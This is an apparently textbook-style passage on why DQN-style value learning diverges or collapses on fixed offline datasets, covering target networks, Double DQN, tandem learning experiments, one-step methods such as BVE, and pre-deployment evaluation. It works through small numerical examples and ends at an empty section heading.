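Several components of DQN improve its stability, and later variants add more. The table shows how they affect the example in which a′ ends the episode. Here w starts at 1, and γ = 0.99, κ = 1.2 and η = 0.1 as before.

| Training rule | Problem it addresses | w after 1,000 updates on (s,a) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error alone | | 123 million |
| Target network, copied every 100 updates | Targets that move with every update | 5.6 |
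| Huber loss, threshold 1 | Very large gradients | 96 |
| Double DQN, copied every 100 updates | Bias from selecting and evaluating an action with the same estimates | 5.6 |
| Equally frequent samples of (s′,a′) | Missing outcomes | 0 |

While the target network is frozen, w moves towards 1.188 times the frozen weight. Each copy then raises the target again, so w is 5.6 after ten copies and about 30 million after 100. The target network greatly slows the growth, but w still moves further from 0 with every copy.

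Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved that combining a target network with ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights, makes several otherwise divergent linear algorithms converge. In the example, a penalty of 0.1w² would reduce the multiplier per copy from 1.188 to 0.99, so w would shrink with each copy. But the penalty applies whether or not the data support a prediction, so it would also lower a well-recorded value of 10, represented by a single weight, to 8.3.

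The Huber loss has no effect until w passes 5.3, when the error in the target exceeds 1. After that, every update adds 0.1 to w, so w grows linearly instead of exponentially, but still without limit.

Double DQN, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver introduced, replaces DQN's target with

r + γQ(s′, argmax Q(s′,a′;θ); θ⁻)

Double DQN selects the action with the current network and evaluates it with the target network. This can reduce maximisation bias, because an action that one network overestimates may have a more accurate value in the other. In online Atari experiments, DQN consistently predicted higher values than the returns its policies earned, and in some games scores fell as the overestimates began. Double DQN's predictions were much closer to the actual returns. In the example, however, s′ has only one action, so Double DQN's target is identical to DQN's.

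The target network is also a delayed copy of the current one, which limits the benefit even with many actions. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) instead trains two value functions, each with its own loss and with targets from the other. This reduced overestimation further and outscored Double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games, all with online data. But if both functions start with the same w in the example, each gets the same target it would have computed for itself, and both diverge. Independent estimates can remove the bias from selecting among noisy estimates, but the estimates for an unseen action may still be wrong on average.

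Gulcehre and colleagues tested Double DQN offline on nine Atari games, using datasets of different sizes. They ran the trained policies and compared the predicted values with the returns earned. Double DQN overestimated severely, and more so with less data. They concluded that extrapolation was the main source, but Double DQN does not fully remove maximisation bias, so the two are hard to separate. When they trained a network with the recorded next action in place of the maximum, overestimation fell drastically, which implicates the maximum whether the errors came from extrapolation or maximisation bias.

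Replay cannot help in the example, because no batch from the buffer contains (s′,a′). It was designed to break up runs of similar frames and reuse data, and offline it keeps sampling a dataset with the same gaps. Prioritised replay, a variant that samples transitions with large errors more often, would draw (s,a) more often as its error grew, which would speed up the divergence. Exploration would supply the missing outcome, because an online agent that reached s′ would have to take a′ and would store the reward of 0.

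None of these components distinguishes supported from unsupported actions, because none of their formulas includes how often a′ appears in s′ in the dataset. If the dataset contained a thousand records of a′ in s′ but the network made the same predictions, every target for (s,a) would be the same. Those records would affect training only through their own updates, and an unseen action has no records to update from.

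### Ensembles and distributional variants

An ensemble trains several networks, or several output layers of one network, and combines their predictions. Averaging reduces the noise in an estimate, and with it some of the maximisation bias, but does not remove an error that all the members share. If every member in the example has κ = 1.2 and trains on the average prediction, the average weight grows by 1.88% per update, as it does for a single network. Random ensemble mixture (REM), which uses a different random weighted average for each update, also diverges if all the members start at the same positive weight.

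The result may change if the members disagree. Suppose one has κ = 1.4 and another has κ = 0.8. Their average is 1.1, so training on the average prediction still diverges because 0.99 × 1.1 exceeds 1. If the target uses the lower of the two predictions instead, it can be at most 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.79 times the second member's weight. That weight then shrinks to 0, and so does the first member's. An ensemble can therefore stop the loop if it lowers the target where its members disagree. Disagreement tends to be greater where data are sparse, but it measures support only indirectly. Two members that both have κ = 1.2 diverge even with the minimum.

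Distributional variants predict the range of possible returns instead of only the average. QR-DQN, for example, predicts a set of quantiles, such as the return that an action should exceed nine times in ten, and averages them to rank the actions. The distribution gives the network more to learn from each transition and can represent risk. In the example, suppose the quantiles at (s,a) are positive and those at (s′,a′) stay 1.2 times as large. The targets are 1.188 times the current quantiles at (s,a), so training pushes them all upwards. The quantile loss limits the size of each step, so growth is linear, as with the Huber loss.

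C51, another distributional variant, assigns probabilities to a fixed grid of returns. The grid's limits keep its estimates from diverging, but an estimate can still be wrong by the grid's full range. A wide distribution does not indicate missing data in either variant. An action with highly random returns should have a wide distribution even if it appears often in the dataset. For an action that is missing from the dataset, the network may predict almost the same return at every quantile.

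### The deadly triad, online and offline

Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data together cause the feedback loop, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the "deadly triad". Removing any one of them makes w converge in the example. A table would have a separate entry for (s′,a′), so updates to (s,a) would not change it. Training on complete observed returns would give (s,a) a fixed target that contains no estimate. On-policy data would include the outcome of a′. *Learning to Play* notes that the triad is a reason to prefer on-policy learning, but a developer who has only someone else's records cannot learn on-policy.

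The triad can cause divergence but does not always do so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) measured how often divergence occurred in online DQN and its variants, testing 336 configurations on 57 Atari games with three runs of each. With clipped rewards and γ = 0.99, true values cannot exceed 100 in magnitude, so the paper called larger estimates "soft divergence".

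Values did not grow without bound in any run. They often rose above a million, but typically fell below 100 again. Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs of Q-learning without a target network and in about 10% of runs of Double DQN. DQN's own target rule was also among the most stable. Runs with unrealistic values tended to score worse, although some with values around 1,000 played reasonably well, presumably because the ranking of the actions was roughly right.

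The experiments also varied each part of the triad, with these results for Q-learning without a target network:

- Bootstrapping after one step led to soft divergence in 94% of runs. Using ten observed rewards before the estimate reduced this to 21%.
- Stronger prioritisation, which makes the training data more off-policy, raised the rate from 52% to 77%. For Double DQN it rose from 2% to 23%.
- Small networks diverged in 53% of runs and larger ones in 67%, contrary to the expectation that a flexible network would behave more like a table.

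These results come from agents that kept collecting data, so they do not show how often DQN diverges on a fixed buffer. A small example from the same paper helps explain the difference. Two states have true values of 0 and predicted values of w and 2w, and the predictions diverge when training samples both states equally often and γ is high enough. Adding a trainable number u, so that the predictions become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), makes them rise at first and then return to 0.

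The same addition does not fix the offline example, where training never samples (s′,a′). Let the predictions be w(1 + u) for (s,a) and w(1.2 + u) for (s′,a′), starting from w = 1 and u = 0. Gradient updates raise w to 19.8 and u to 18.8, which makes the predictions 392 for (s,a) and 396 for (s′,a′). Since 0.99 × 396 = 392, the training error is zero and learning stops, although both true values are 0. A stable value curve and a low training loss therefore do not prove that offline training has found the right values.

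Experiments have shown much worse behaviour offline. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous actions, on a million transitions from an expert controlling a simulated one-legged robot. The learned policy soon moved away from the expert's actions, the value estimates rapidly diverged and the agent failed to learn. Continuous control is harder than Atari because every state has infinitely many unseen actions. Bootstrapping also only partly explains offline failure. In later Atari experiments with a passive learner, it amplified the failure but did not cause it.

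## Why the same algorithm copes when it collects its own data

In the feedback-loop example, divergence stopped once training included one real outcome of the unseen action for every seven samples of the recorded one. An agent that collects its own data tends to get such outcomes without being designed to, because it tries the actions it overvalues. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback.

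Suppose a state has two actions. The agent correctly values one at 1 and predicts 5 for the other, which actually ends the episode with a reward of 0. A greedy agent takes the overvalued action. If each try moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 0, the estimate falls to 4.5, then 4.05, and after 16 episodes it is below 1. The agent then switches to the better action.

If the untried action had been worth 8, the agent would have discovered something useful. Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error may even benefit an online agent, since it tends to try unfamiliar actions that it overvalues and so collects data about them. But a greedy agent avoids actions it undervalues, so it needs random exploration to correct those estimates.

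With a fixed buffer, the prediction of 5 could persist through training because no outcome of 0 would enter the data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that online learning can be unsafe because the agent explores, and offline learning can be unsafe because the agent cannot check its extrapolations.

Poor offline results alone do not show that this feedback matters, because the cause may be a poor dataset. A fair test has to train two learners on the same data and let only one of them influence which data are collected.

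### Three datasets from a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues ran such a test on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous actions. DDPG's training target uses the action its policy network outputs, so a wrong guess about an unrecorded action can spread much as it does in DQN.

They trained offline agents on the expert data and on two datasets from DDPG agents that were still learning:

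| Dataset | Contents | Result for the offline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything an agent experienced in a million steps of training, with heavy random noise in its actions | Lower returns than the agent that collected the data; highly unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | The experience of an agent with less noise, which trained on the same buffer at the same time | A large gap in returns in every trial; divergent value estimates |
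| Imitation | A million transitions from a trained expert | Failure to learn; rapidly diverging value estimates |

The concurrent dataset gives the clearest comparison. Both agents used the same algorithm and buffer and differed only in their starting weights and in which one controlled the robot. The agent in control learned to hop and its value estimates stayed highly stable, so the data were good enough to learn from, at least for the network that collected them. In the final buffer dataset, heavy noise meant to provide broad coverage did not solve the problem either.

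These experiments leave open how DQN would do with a handful of discrete actions, where random exploration can try every option.

### Two networks, one stream of data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the concurrent design to DQN and called it tandem learning. An "active" Double DQN plays the game and fills a replay buffer. A "passive" Double DQN, with the same architecture but different starting weights, trains on the same batches in the same order. Training lasted 200 rounds of a million steps each. After each round, both agents played separately to measure their scores.

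Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active agent. The same gap appeared in simple control tasks, in simplified versions of Atari games, and with R2D2, a larger agent with memory.

The two networks predicted similar values for the actions that the active agent usually took, but agreed less on other actions. After 100 million steps, their greedy actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training. Smaller errors could also cause failure. If the best action is worth 10 and another is worth 9, an error of 1.1 is enough to reverse their order, and in many games one wrong move loses a life.

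A small table of values shows how the same data can be enough for one learner and not for another. The table covers one state with three actions, each of which ends the episode. Every update moves an entry a tenth of the way towards the observed reward.

| | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Active agent at the start | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Passive agent at the start | 2 | 0 | 4 |
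| Active agent after training | 3 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Passive agent after training | 3 | 0.7 | 4 |

The active agent goes right 11 times, until its estimate for right drops below 2, and goes left from then on. The passive agent learns from the same records that left is worth 3, but it overestimates waiting. The data corrected the error of the active agent, which collected them, but they include no waiting because that agent never tried it. The passive agent therefore waits and earns 1. Random exploration would eventually add some waiting to the data, which would be enough for an agent that stores its values in a table.

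Ostrovski and colleagues next tested how much of the gap came from bootstrapping. In computing the passive agent's targets, they used the active agent's networks to select the next action, evaluate it, or do both. When the active agent's networks did both, the two agents trained on identical inputs and targets. The passive network then no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but it still learned effectively only in the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore explains the overestimation, but most of the gap in scores remains without it.

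Training the passive network to copy the active network's predictions for every action, including actions missing from the data, helped much more. The gap shrank greatly and disappeared in some games, though it persisted in others. In the table above, copying would replace the passive agent's 4 for waiting with the active agent's 0.

The quality of the targets still matters. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) describes a related experiment in which a passive network learned to fit another network's targets. When a small network produced the targets, the passive network had higher errors on held-out data, regardless of its own size.

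More training did not help the passive agent either. It did worse with two or four updates for each update of the active agent. Changing the optimiser from RMSProp to Adam raised both agents' scores but left the relative gap between them about the same.

### Which data narrow the gap

If missing actions cause the problem, a more random active agent should produce better data for the passive one. Ostrovski and colleagues varied the exploration rate ε from 0.001 to 0.1 and found that the passive agent's score, as a fraction of the active agent's, rose substantially with more exploration. The active agent may do worse at high ε in games that need precise control, so a higher ratio may not mean a higher passive score.

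By contrast, randomness in the game barely changed the gap. With "sticky actions", the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new choice. This makes outcomes less predictable but gives the agent no reason to choose different actions.

Enlarging the passive agent's buffer from one million transitions to four million helped somewhat, but it mainly delayed the agent's decline. The researchers suspected that dataset size explained why their results were so much worse than earlier offline results that used data from an agent's entire training.

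Training on self-generated data had the largest effect. In four games, the passive agent also played, and its training batches included some of its own experience. A share of 10% to 20% reduced the gap substantially, and 50% removed it.

Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, ran a related test on 55 Atari games. A passive Double DQN agent played 10% of the training episodes, an active agent played the rest, and both learned from the same batches of the combined data. The passive agent still scored well below the active one. The two results are compatible, since playing 10% of the episodes can help the passive agent a great deal without being enough for it to match the active one.

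Lin and colleagues also trained ensembles of ten networks that took turns to play and shared all their data. In most games, an individual member did worse than a single Double DQN with the same total amount of experience. Each member learned mostly from data that the others had collected. Every member still played the game itself, so a lack of access to new data does not explain the loss. Letting the members vote on each action often made up for the loss, which may be why earlier work on ensembles had overlooked it.

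### Collapse from a good starting point

In the tandem experiments, the passive agent began with its own random weights. Ostrovski and colleagues removed this difference in starting weights in what they called the forked tandem. They trained one agent normally for 25, 50 or 100 million steps and then copied it. The original stopped learning, and the copy kept training without control over the data. The copy therefore started with a policy that already played well, and in most versions it learned from games played by that same policy.

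| Data after the fork | Training rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New games played by the frozen original | Double DQN | Rapid collapse in all but the easiest games |
| The replay buffer as it stood at the fork | Double DQN | Slower collapse |
| New games played by an original that trains for a million steps, then resets to its weights at the fork, repeatedly | Double DQN | Better than with a frozen original, but not clearly different from the fixed buffer |
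| New games played by the frozen original | SARSA | Collapse |
| New games played by the frozen original | Regression on observed returns | Prediction error falls, but the policy collapses |
| New games played by the frozen original, with new random weights for the learner | Regression on observed returns | Prediction error falls, but scores never exceed those of random play |

A copy of a trained Q-network kept its performance better when it trained on a fixed million transitions from many versions of the original's policy than when it trained on an unlimited supply of new games from one frozen version. The fixed dataset contained more actions that the current policy would not choose. Raising ε, the probability of a random action, for the frozen original also helped the copy keep its performance.

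Performance collapsed even though the regression targets contained no bootstrapped estimate and no maximum. The targets were the returns that actually followed each recorded action, and the network learned to predict them accurately. But its predictions for rarely recorded actions were sometimes too high, and the policy chose those actions when it played. Of the steps described so far, only poor predictions for unfamiliar actions and the absence of correction were needed for this collapse.

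A network can lose what it had learned by the fork because the values of different actions depend on shared weights. It had learned to give bad actions low values partly because the agent tried them. Further training on other actions shifts those values, and nothing in the data moves them back.

These shifts can be fast. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that a single update changed Double DQN's greedy action in about 9% of states. The median estimate among more than 50 specialists they had surveyed was that changing 10% would take 1,000 updates. The rapid changes continued when a forked copy of the agent trained on a fixed data distribution and when it trained on observed returns, but dropped sharply when only a linear output layer could change.

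Schaul and colleagues suggest that this churn partly explains the forked collapse. Churn can also help an online agent explore. In many Atari games, Double DQN learned well even with ε set to 0 after an initial phase, because its greedy policy changed often enough for the agent to try different actions. When an update changes which action an online agent ranks highest, the agent can try that action and observe the result, whereas a forked copy keeps training without this feedback.

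When the active and passive networks shared every layer except the linear output layer, the passive agent performed about as well as the active one. In the forked version, freezing every layer except the output layer greatly reduced the collapse, while freezing fewer layers made little difference. This suggests that the harm comes mainly from retraining the network's internal features on another agent's data.

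The evidence on network size is less clear. Ostrovski and colleagues report smaller gaps for wider networks and larger gaps for deeper ones in their main text, but the reverse in their appendix. Schaul and colleagues found more churn in deeper networks, which fits the main text's result on depth.

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) repeated both kinds of tandem experiment. It tested whether the passive network fails because its internal features become too alike, which reduces their "effective rank". The passive network did have a lower rank, but the difference was too small to explain its often catastrophic scores. In the forked version, training on observed returns raised the rank, but performance still fell. In most games it fell less than with Q-learning, so bootstrapping and the maximum seem to make the collapse worse.

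### Is training unstable on almost any fixed data?

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution if training continues indefinitely without strong regularisation or other built-in constraints. They think a flexible network will eventually exploit gaps in the data, much as a network overfits when it trains too long on a fixed set of examples.

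The forked tandem experiment is the best evidence for this. The learner started with excellent weights and trained on on-policy data, yet its performance still collapsed under three different training rules. But nearly all the data came from policies that chose the action with the highest estimated value most of the time. Such data are a small and unusually narrow sample of possible distributions, so the experiments cannot support a claim about "almost any" distribution.

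The same paper also contains exceptions. Passive agents did well in Pong, which has only three actions and where many mistakes have no lasting effect. More exploration reduced the gap between passive and active agents, and training only the output layer nearly removed it. A passive QR-DQN, the distributional variant, matched the active Double DQN in Space Invaders and beat it in Breakout, but struggled in Pong and Seaquest. In an older exception on a much simpler task, Riedmiller's networks learned reliably to balance a pole from 200 or more episodes of random pushes.

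The more recent *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a wider range of data, covering 31 tasks. It used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on experience simulated by that model. Agents that learned from another agent's data generally did worse, whether they received the data in the original order or all at once. They also predicted high returns for behaviour that earned little. Since DreamerV3 differs greatly from DQN, this result suggests that the need for feedback is not limited to Q-learning.

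The type of data made a large difference:

- **Expert data:** Training on only the later, more skilled half of another agent's experience made offline performance worse, because those data covered fewer states.
- **Exploration data:** When an agent collected data by seeking out situations that its model predicted poorly, offline learners generally did better than that agent. In some tasks they matched an online agent trained on the task itself. In two difficult tasks, however, they did much worse than agents with task-directed data.
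- **Self-generated data:** Adding 10% of the learner's own experience at regular intervals largely restored online performance. Adding only 1% sometimes made training less stable.

Chen and colleagues also let the learner collect new data only when its model's errors during test runs were more than 1.35 times its errors on the buffer. This achieved similar performance with an average of 5.67% new data, ranging from none in two tasks to 20% in another. These percentages don't include the test runs, which also required interaction with the environment.

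Together, the experiments support the narrower conjecture that deep value learning tends to be unstable on fixed data collected by a different, mostly greedy policy. Broad exploration can make up for some of the missing feedback, but only if it also covers what a good policy needs.

### When online feedback fails

Errors can persist even when the algorithm collects new data. In the example with two actions, the observed reward was the correct target, so every try improved the estimate. Kumar and colleagues argue that this can fail with bootstrapping, because the target then depends on the estimated value of the next state, and more visits to the current state do not correct that estimate.

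A small tree illustrates the problem. Each episode starts at the root, passes through one of two middle states and ends at one of four leaves, where the agent chooses a final action and receives a reward. With random choices, the agent visits the root four times as often as any one leaf. But only the leaves provide rewards, and the values of the states above depend on the values at the leaves. If the approximator makes some states share values, frequent updates near the root can also undo corrections at the leaves. Updating the leaves before the states above them avoids most of the problem.

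Kumar and colleagues also proved that this can make learning extremely slow. In a family of problems with 2ᴴ states, Q-learning needs a number of complete fitting rounds that grows at least in proportion to γ⁻ᴴ, even if all transitions are available and the approximator can represent the right values almost exactly. For H = 100, γ⁻ᴴ is about 38,000 when γ = 0.9 but only 2.7 when γ = 0.99. The theorem therefore provides little information about DQN's speed at 0.99, the discount factor commonly used for Atari.

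To measure the problem, they tracked the average value error

E[ |Q(s,a) − Q∗(s,a)| ]

over the states and actions that the current policy visits. In small environments where the true values were known, this error sometimes rose for long periods, and it tended to rise most in the states that the policy visited most. This happened even though the algorithm had access to every transition. When they supplied true values as targets, visits reduced the error as expected.

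The remedy, DisCor, estimates the error Δ in the value used by each target and weights that transition in proportion to exp(−γΔ/τ), where τ controls how strongly the weights differ. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 1, a transition where Δ = 2 gets about 14% of the weight of one with no error. On a benchmark of ten robot tasks, DisCor raised the success rate of an actor-critic algorithm by 50%. It also usually improved on DQN in three Atari games.

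DisCor shows that online learning can waste some of its corrective feedback, but the tandem experiments show that removing the feedback is usually worse. On a fixed buffer, DisCor would also have to extrapolate the error for actions with no recorded outcomes.

Feedback can also arrive too slowly. Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, trained an online agent to make a simulated dog walk and found that its value errors were larger for actions that the current policy would take in previously visited states than for held-out transitions from the agent's past. Overestimation grew as they increased the number of updates per new sample from 1 to 8 and then to 16. Values did not diverge completely, because new data kept arriving, but severe early overestimates took a long time to fade.

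Voelcker and colleagues then replaced 5% of each training batch with transitions from a learned model of the environment, which predicted what would happen if the current policy acted in recorded states. This was enough to stabilise training with many updates per sample. A learned model can thus supply some of the missing feedback if it predicts the results of those actions accurately enough.

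## What happens when the trained network chooses actions

After offline training, a developer freezes the network's weights and lets the agent act by the greedy policy:

π(s) = argmax Q(s,a)

DQN's training targets use the same maximum, so overestimated actions are more likely to be chosen both during training and after deployment. A wrong choice during training makes a training target inaccurate, while after deployment the agent actually takes the wrong action.

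### Accurate on the data, wrong in action

Greedy choice can fail even if the network's predictions are exact for recorded actions and unbiased for the rest. Suppose a state has 18 actions and the dataset contains only one of them, which is worth 10 and predicted correctly. The other 17 are each worth 8, and their prediction errors are independent and uniform between −3 and 3, so each has a one-in-six chance of a prediction above 10. The chance that at least one exceeds 10 is 1 − (5/6)¹⁷, or about 95%, and the agent then loses two points by choosing an unseen action. With only two unseen actions, the chance would be 31%.

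As in the training targets, the maximum does not account for how many records support a prediction. A wide lead over the second-best action does not show that the prediction is reliable, because a large overestimate also produces a wide lead.

The agent also has to choose an action at every step. If the task allows doing nothing, that counts as an action too, and its predicted value may have little data behind it. A developer could filter out poorly covered actions before taking the maximum, or add a rule that hands control to a person, but both require a measure of how well the dataset covers each action in the current state, which plain DQN lacks.

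The agent also doesn't learn from the results of its actions. The online agent that valued a worthless action at 5 corrected its estimate after 16 tries, but a frozen network would still predict 5 after 16,000 tries. If the overvalued action leaves the state unchanged, the agent repeats it until something else ends the episode.

### From one deviation to unfamiliar states

Suppose the agent has a 1% chance at each step of choosing an overvalued, unsupported action. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one such choice is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Over 13 steps it is 12%, so the risk is much higher in long tasks.

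This calculation assumes that the chance is the same at every step, which is plausible only until the first deviation. After that, the agent may be in a state that the dataset does not contain, where all its predictions are guesses. The total harm then depends on how quickly the agent returns to states in the dataset. The table shows the average number of steps it spends in unfamiliar states if every deviation leads to one.

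| Chance per step of returning to familiar states | Steps in unfamiliar states, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 17 |
| 0% | 113 |

A single deviation does little harm if the unsupported action is nearly as good as the best one, or if it leads to a state that the data cover well. A robot that enters the wrong corridor can turn back if the dataset shows robots leaving that corridor. A deviation is serious if the agent cannot undo it, as with a lost life or an excessive dose, or if it leads to a state missing from the dataset. Data from a behaviour policy that sometimes makes mistakes can be more useful than flawless data because they show how to recover.

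Training cannot account for this drift because it averages only over states in the dataset. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the severity of this approximation depends on how closely the states the new policy visits match those in the dataset.

A small experiment in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) shows that flawless data may help DQN very little. The task was to reach a goal in a 6-by-6 grid by turning left, turning right or moving forward. The dataset held 1,000 episodes from an expert that needed about six steps each time. A program that copied the expert's actions did well, but DQN failed. The paper attributes this failure to the difference between the recorded states and actions and those of the learned policy. But DQN also used unseen actions in its training targets, so the experiment does not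 show whether the failure arose during training or when the trained network chose actions.

### Taking the maximum out of training

One-step methods help to separate the two stages. As *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes them, they first estimate the values of the behaviour policy and then improve on that policy once. The version closest to DQN is behaviour value estimation (BVE), which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced. Its training target is

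y = r + γQ(s′,a′;θ⁻)

where a′ is the action recorded in s′. This is the SARSA target, applied to a fixed dataset. The maximum appears only when the trained agent acts, and it then takes the action with the highest value.

The earlier two-state example, with every table entry starting at 2, shows which error this removes. Q-learning gave state 1 a value of 1.8. BVE uses the logged action in its target, which keeps the error out of the target and gives state 1 the correct value of 0.9. The entry for the unseen action is still 2, though, so the greedy policy takes that action and earns 0.

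Stopping after one improvement can also make the agent miss better actions, because each value estimates the return if the recorded agent makes all later choices. Suppose action A leads to a second state, where the recorded agent earned 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Action B ends the episode with 3 points. Without discounting, BVE gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 3, so the agent chooses B, although taking A and then the right second action would earn 10.

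In other tasks, one improvement is enough to reach an optimal policy. Gulcehre and colleagues proved this for deterministic tasks with finite episodes, no discounting and only two possible final rewards. The proof also requires the behaviour policy to have some chance of reaching the higher reward wherever it is attainable. The greedy policy then only has to choose actions that keep the higher reward attainable. In a grid world that did not meet these conditions, a random policy had a value of −9.5 at the start, one improvement raised it to 42.16, and the optimum was 42.36. These results assume exact values for every action, which a network trained on a dataset with gaps does not have.

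### A penalty on the ranking of actions

To make the final maximum safer, Gulcehre and colleagues added a ranking regulariser to the training loss. For each recorded pair (s,a), it penalises every other action b whose predicted value is not at least a margin ν below that of a:

w(s) Σ max(Q(s,b) − Q(s,a) + ν, 0)²

If ν = 0.05 and the network predicts 1 for the recorded action, another action predicted at 1.2 adds 0.25² = 0.0625 before weighting, while one predicted at 0.9 adds nothing.

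Without the weight w(s), the penalty would favour frequent actions even if they were bad. The weight is exp[(G − Ḡ)/β], where G is the recorded return after s, Ḡ is the dataset average and β is 0.5. A state gets a weight of 2.7 if its return was 0.5 above average and 0.37 if it was 0.5 below. The penalty therefore favours actions from successful episodes over unseen actions and actions from unsuccessful episodes.

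Across 37 Atari games, the combined method, R-BVE, outperformed the other offline methods tested, including several with their own safeguards. Tests on nine other games varied the two components separately. On the full datasets, BVE and Double DQN had similar median scores, and adding the regulariser to either gave the largest improvement. On smaller subsets, BVE did considerably better than Double DQN.

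The similar scores on full data suggest that the maximum in the targets did little damage there, whereas it did more damage with less data. BVE's targets contain no unseen actions, so the regulariser cannot have helped BVE by removing them. Much of the benefit probably comes from better action choice, but the regulariser also steers the policy towards successful play, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of keeping to actions the dataset supports.

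A navigation task in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments, gives further evidence of failure at the second stage. On data from a fixed expert policy, copying the expert beat every value-based method, including BVE and R-BVE. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the expert's decisions with random ones, copying became much worse and R-BVE overtook it. Removing the maximum from training was not enough when the data showed little besides the expert's choices, which agrees with the SARSA learner's collapse in the forked tandem experiment.

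### Is one step enough?

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, compared improving a policy once with improving it repeatedly in continuous control. All versions used the same penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. The one-step version estimated the behaviour policy's values and improved the policy once. The multi-step version repeated both steps for several rounds, estimating the new policy's values each time. The iterative version alternated single gradient steps of value estimation and policy improvement.

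With medium-quality data for the simulated Hopper robot, one step of policy improvement scored 83, compared with 53 for multi-step and 54 for iterative training. With random data for the simulated HalfCheetah robot, one step scored only 7, compared with 14 for multi-step and 16 for iterative training. Repeated improvement can go further when the data cover many actions, and a random policy leaves much to improve.

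Brandfonbrener and colleagues identify two causes of failure in the repeated versions. First, the data contain fewer relevant samples as the policy moves away from them. Second, each round optimises the policy against value estimates that contain errors, and later rounds amplify those errors by reusing the same data. The one-step version avoids both problems during value learning. Its policy also stays close to the data when it acts, unlike an unrestricted greedy policy.

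In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) trained a chain of policies and deployed only the last. Each policy was trained to choose actions with high predicted values while staying close to the previous policy. This replaces one large step away from the data with several small ones. They mainly tested TD3+BC, a continuous-control method that balances high predicted values against closeness to recorded actions.

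| Total allowance for moving away from the data | Average score with one step | Average score with four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Intermediate | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Large | 19.3 | 41.4 |

The gain from four steps may come partly from the value targets, as well as from how the policy moves. TD3+BC uses a policy to choose the next actions in these targets. The four-step chain used its first policy for this, which stayed closer to the recorded actions than the single-step policy did, even though the deployed policy moved further from them. Anchoring each later policy to the first one, instead of to the policy before it, gave almost the same average score.

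Choi and colleagues also used IQL, whose value learning does not depend on the policy, so that extra steps could affect only the choice of actions. More steps helped on some datasets, but on two expert datasets a single step did well and performance collapsed with more. The answer to the question in the paper's title therefore depends on the data and the method.

Repeating the improvement with the same values would not change DQN's choices, because the agent can already compare all its discrete actions and find the one with the highest predicted value. Further improvement would require new value estimates, and computing them would risk bootstrapping from actions the dataset doesn't support.

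### Looking for failure before deployment

A policy can be unsafe even when its training loss is low. The loss measures the Bellman error, the difference between a prediction and its target. Suppose every prediction along a long path is too high by 10. With γ = 0.99, the targets are too high by 9.9, so the Bellman error is 0.1. If the errors alternated between +10 and −10, the Bellman error would be 19.9, although the predictions would be no further from the truth.

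*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) found this problem in trained networks. Methods that directly minimised the Bellman error achieved lower Bellman errors than iterative methods such as fitted Q iteration, but their values were less accurate. With off-policy data, the Bellman error could be near zero while the value error was large, even for state-action pairs in the dataset.

Any prediction above the greatest possible return is an error. With clipped Atari rewards and γ = 0.99, that limit is 100. Developers should check for such predictions throughout training, because the soft divergence that van Hasselt and colleagues observed often subsided later, and a final check could miss it. An agent can still choose badly when its predictions stay below the limit, as in the example with 18 actions, where no prediction exceeds 11.

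Developers can also count the states in which the greedy action is rare among the actions recorded in similar states. This count shows how much the policy relies on extrapolation, but not whether the extrapolated values are wrong. It covers only states in the dataset.

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the policy's return from the records. One approach, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would likely have produced. A greedy policy gives probability 1 to one action in each state, so an episode counts only if every recorded action matches the policy's choice. If the policy agrees with the records 80% of the time, independently at each step, only 5.5% of 13-step episodes count.

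Another approach is to fit a model of the environment, or a second value function, and use it to predict what the policy would earn. This uses all the data, but it has to estimate the outcomes of the same unsupported actions and can make the same mistakes. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two approaches:

V = V̂(s) + ρ[r + γV′ − Q̂(s,a)]

Here V̂ and Q̂ are the model's estimates, V′ is the combined estimate from the next step, and ρ is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. If the greedy policy would have acted differently, ρ is 0 and only V̂(s) remains. For example, if the model predicts a value of 12 for a patient who died, and the policy would have chosen another treatment, the estimate stays at 12 despite the recorded death.

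### Scores chosen by playing the game

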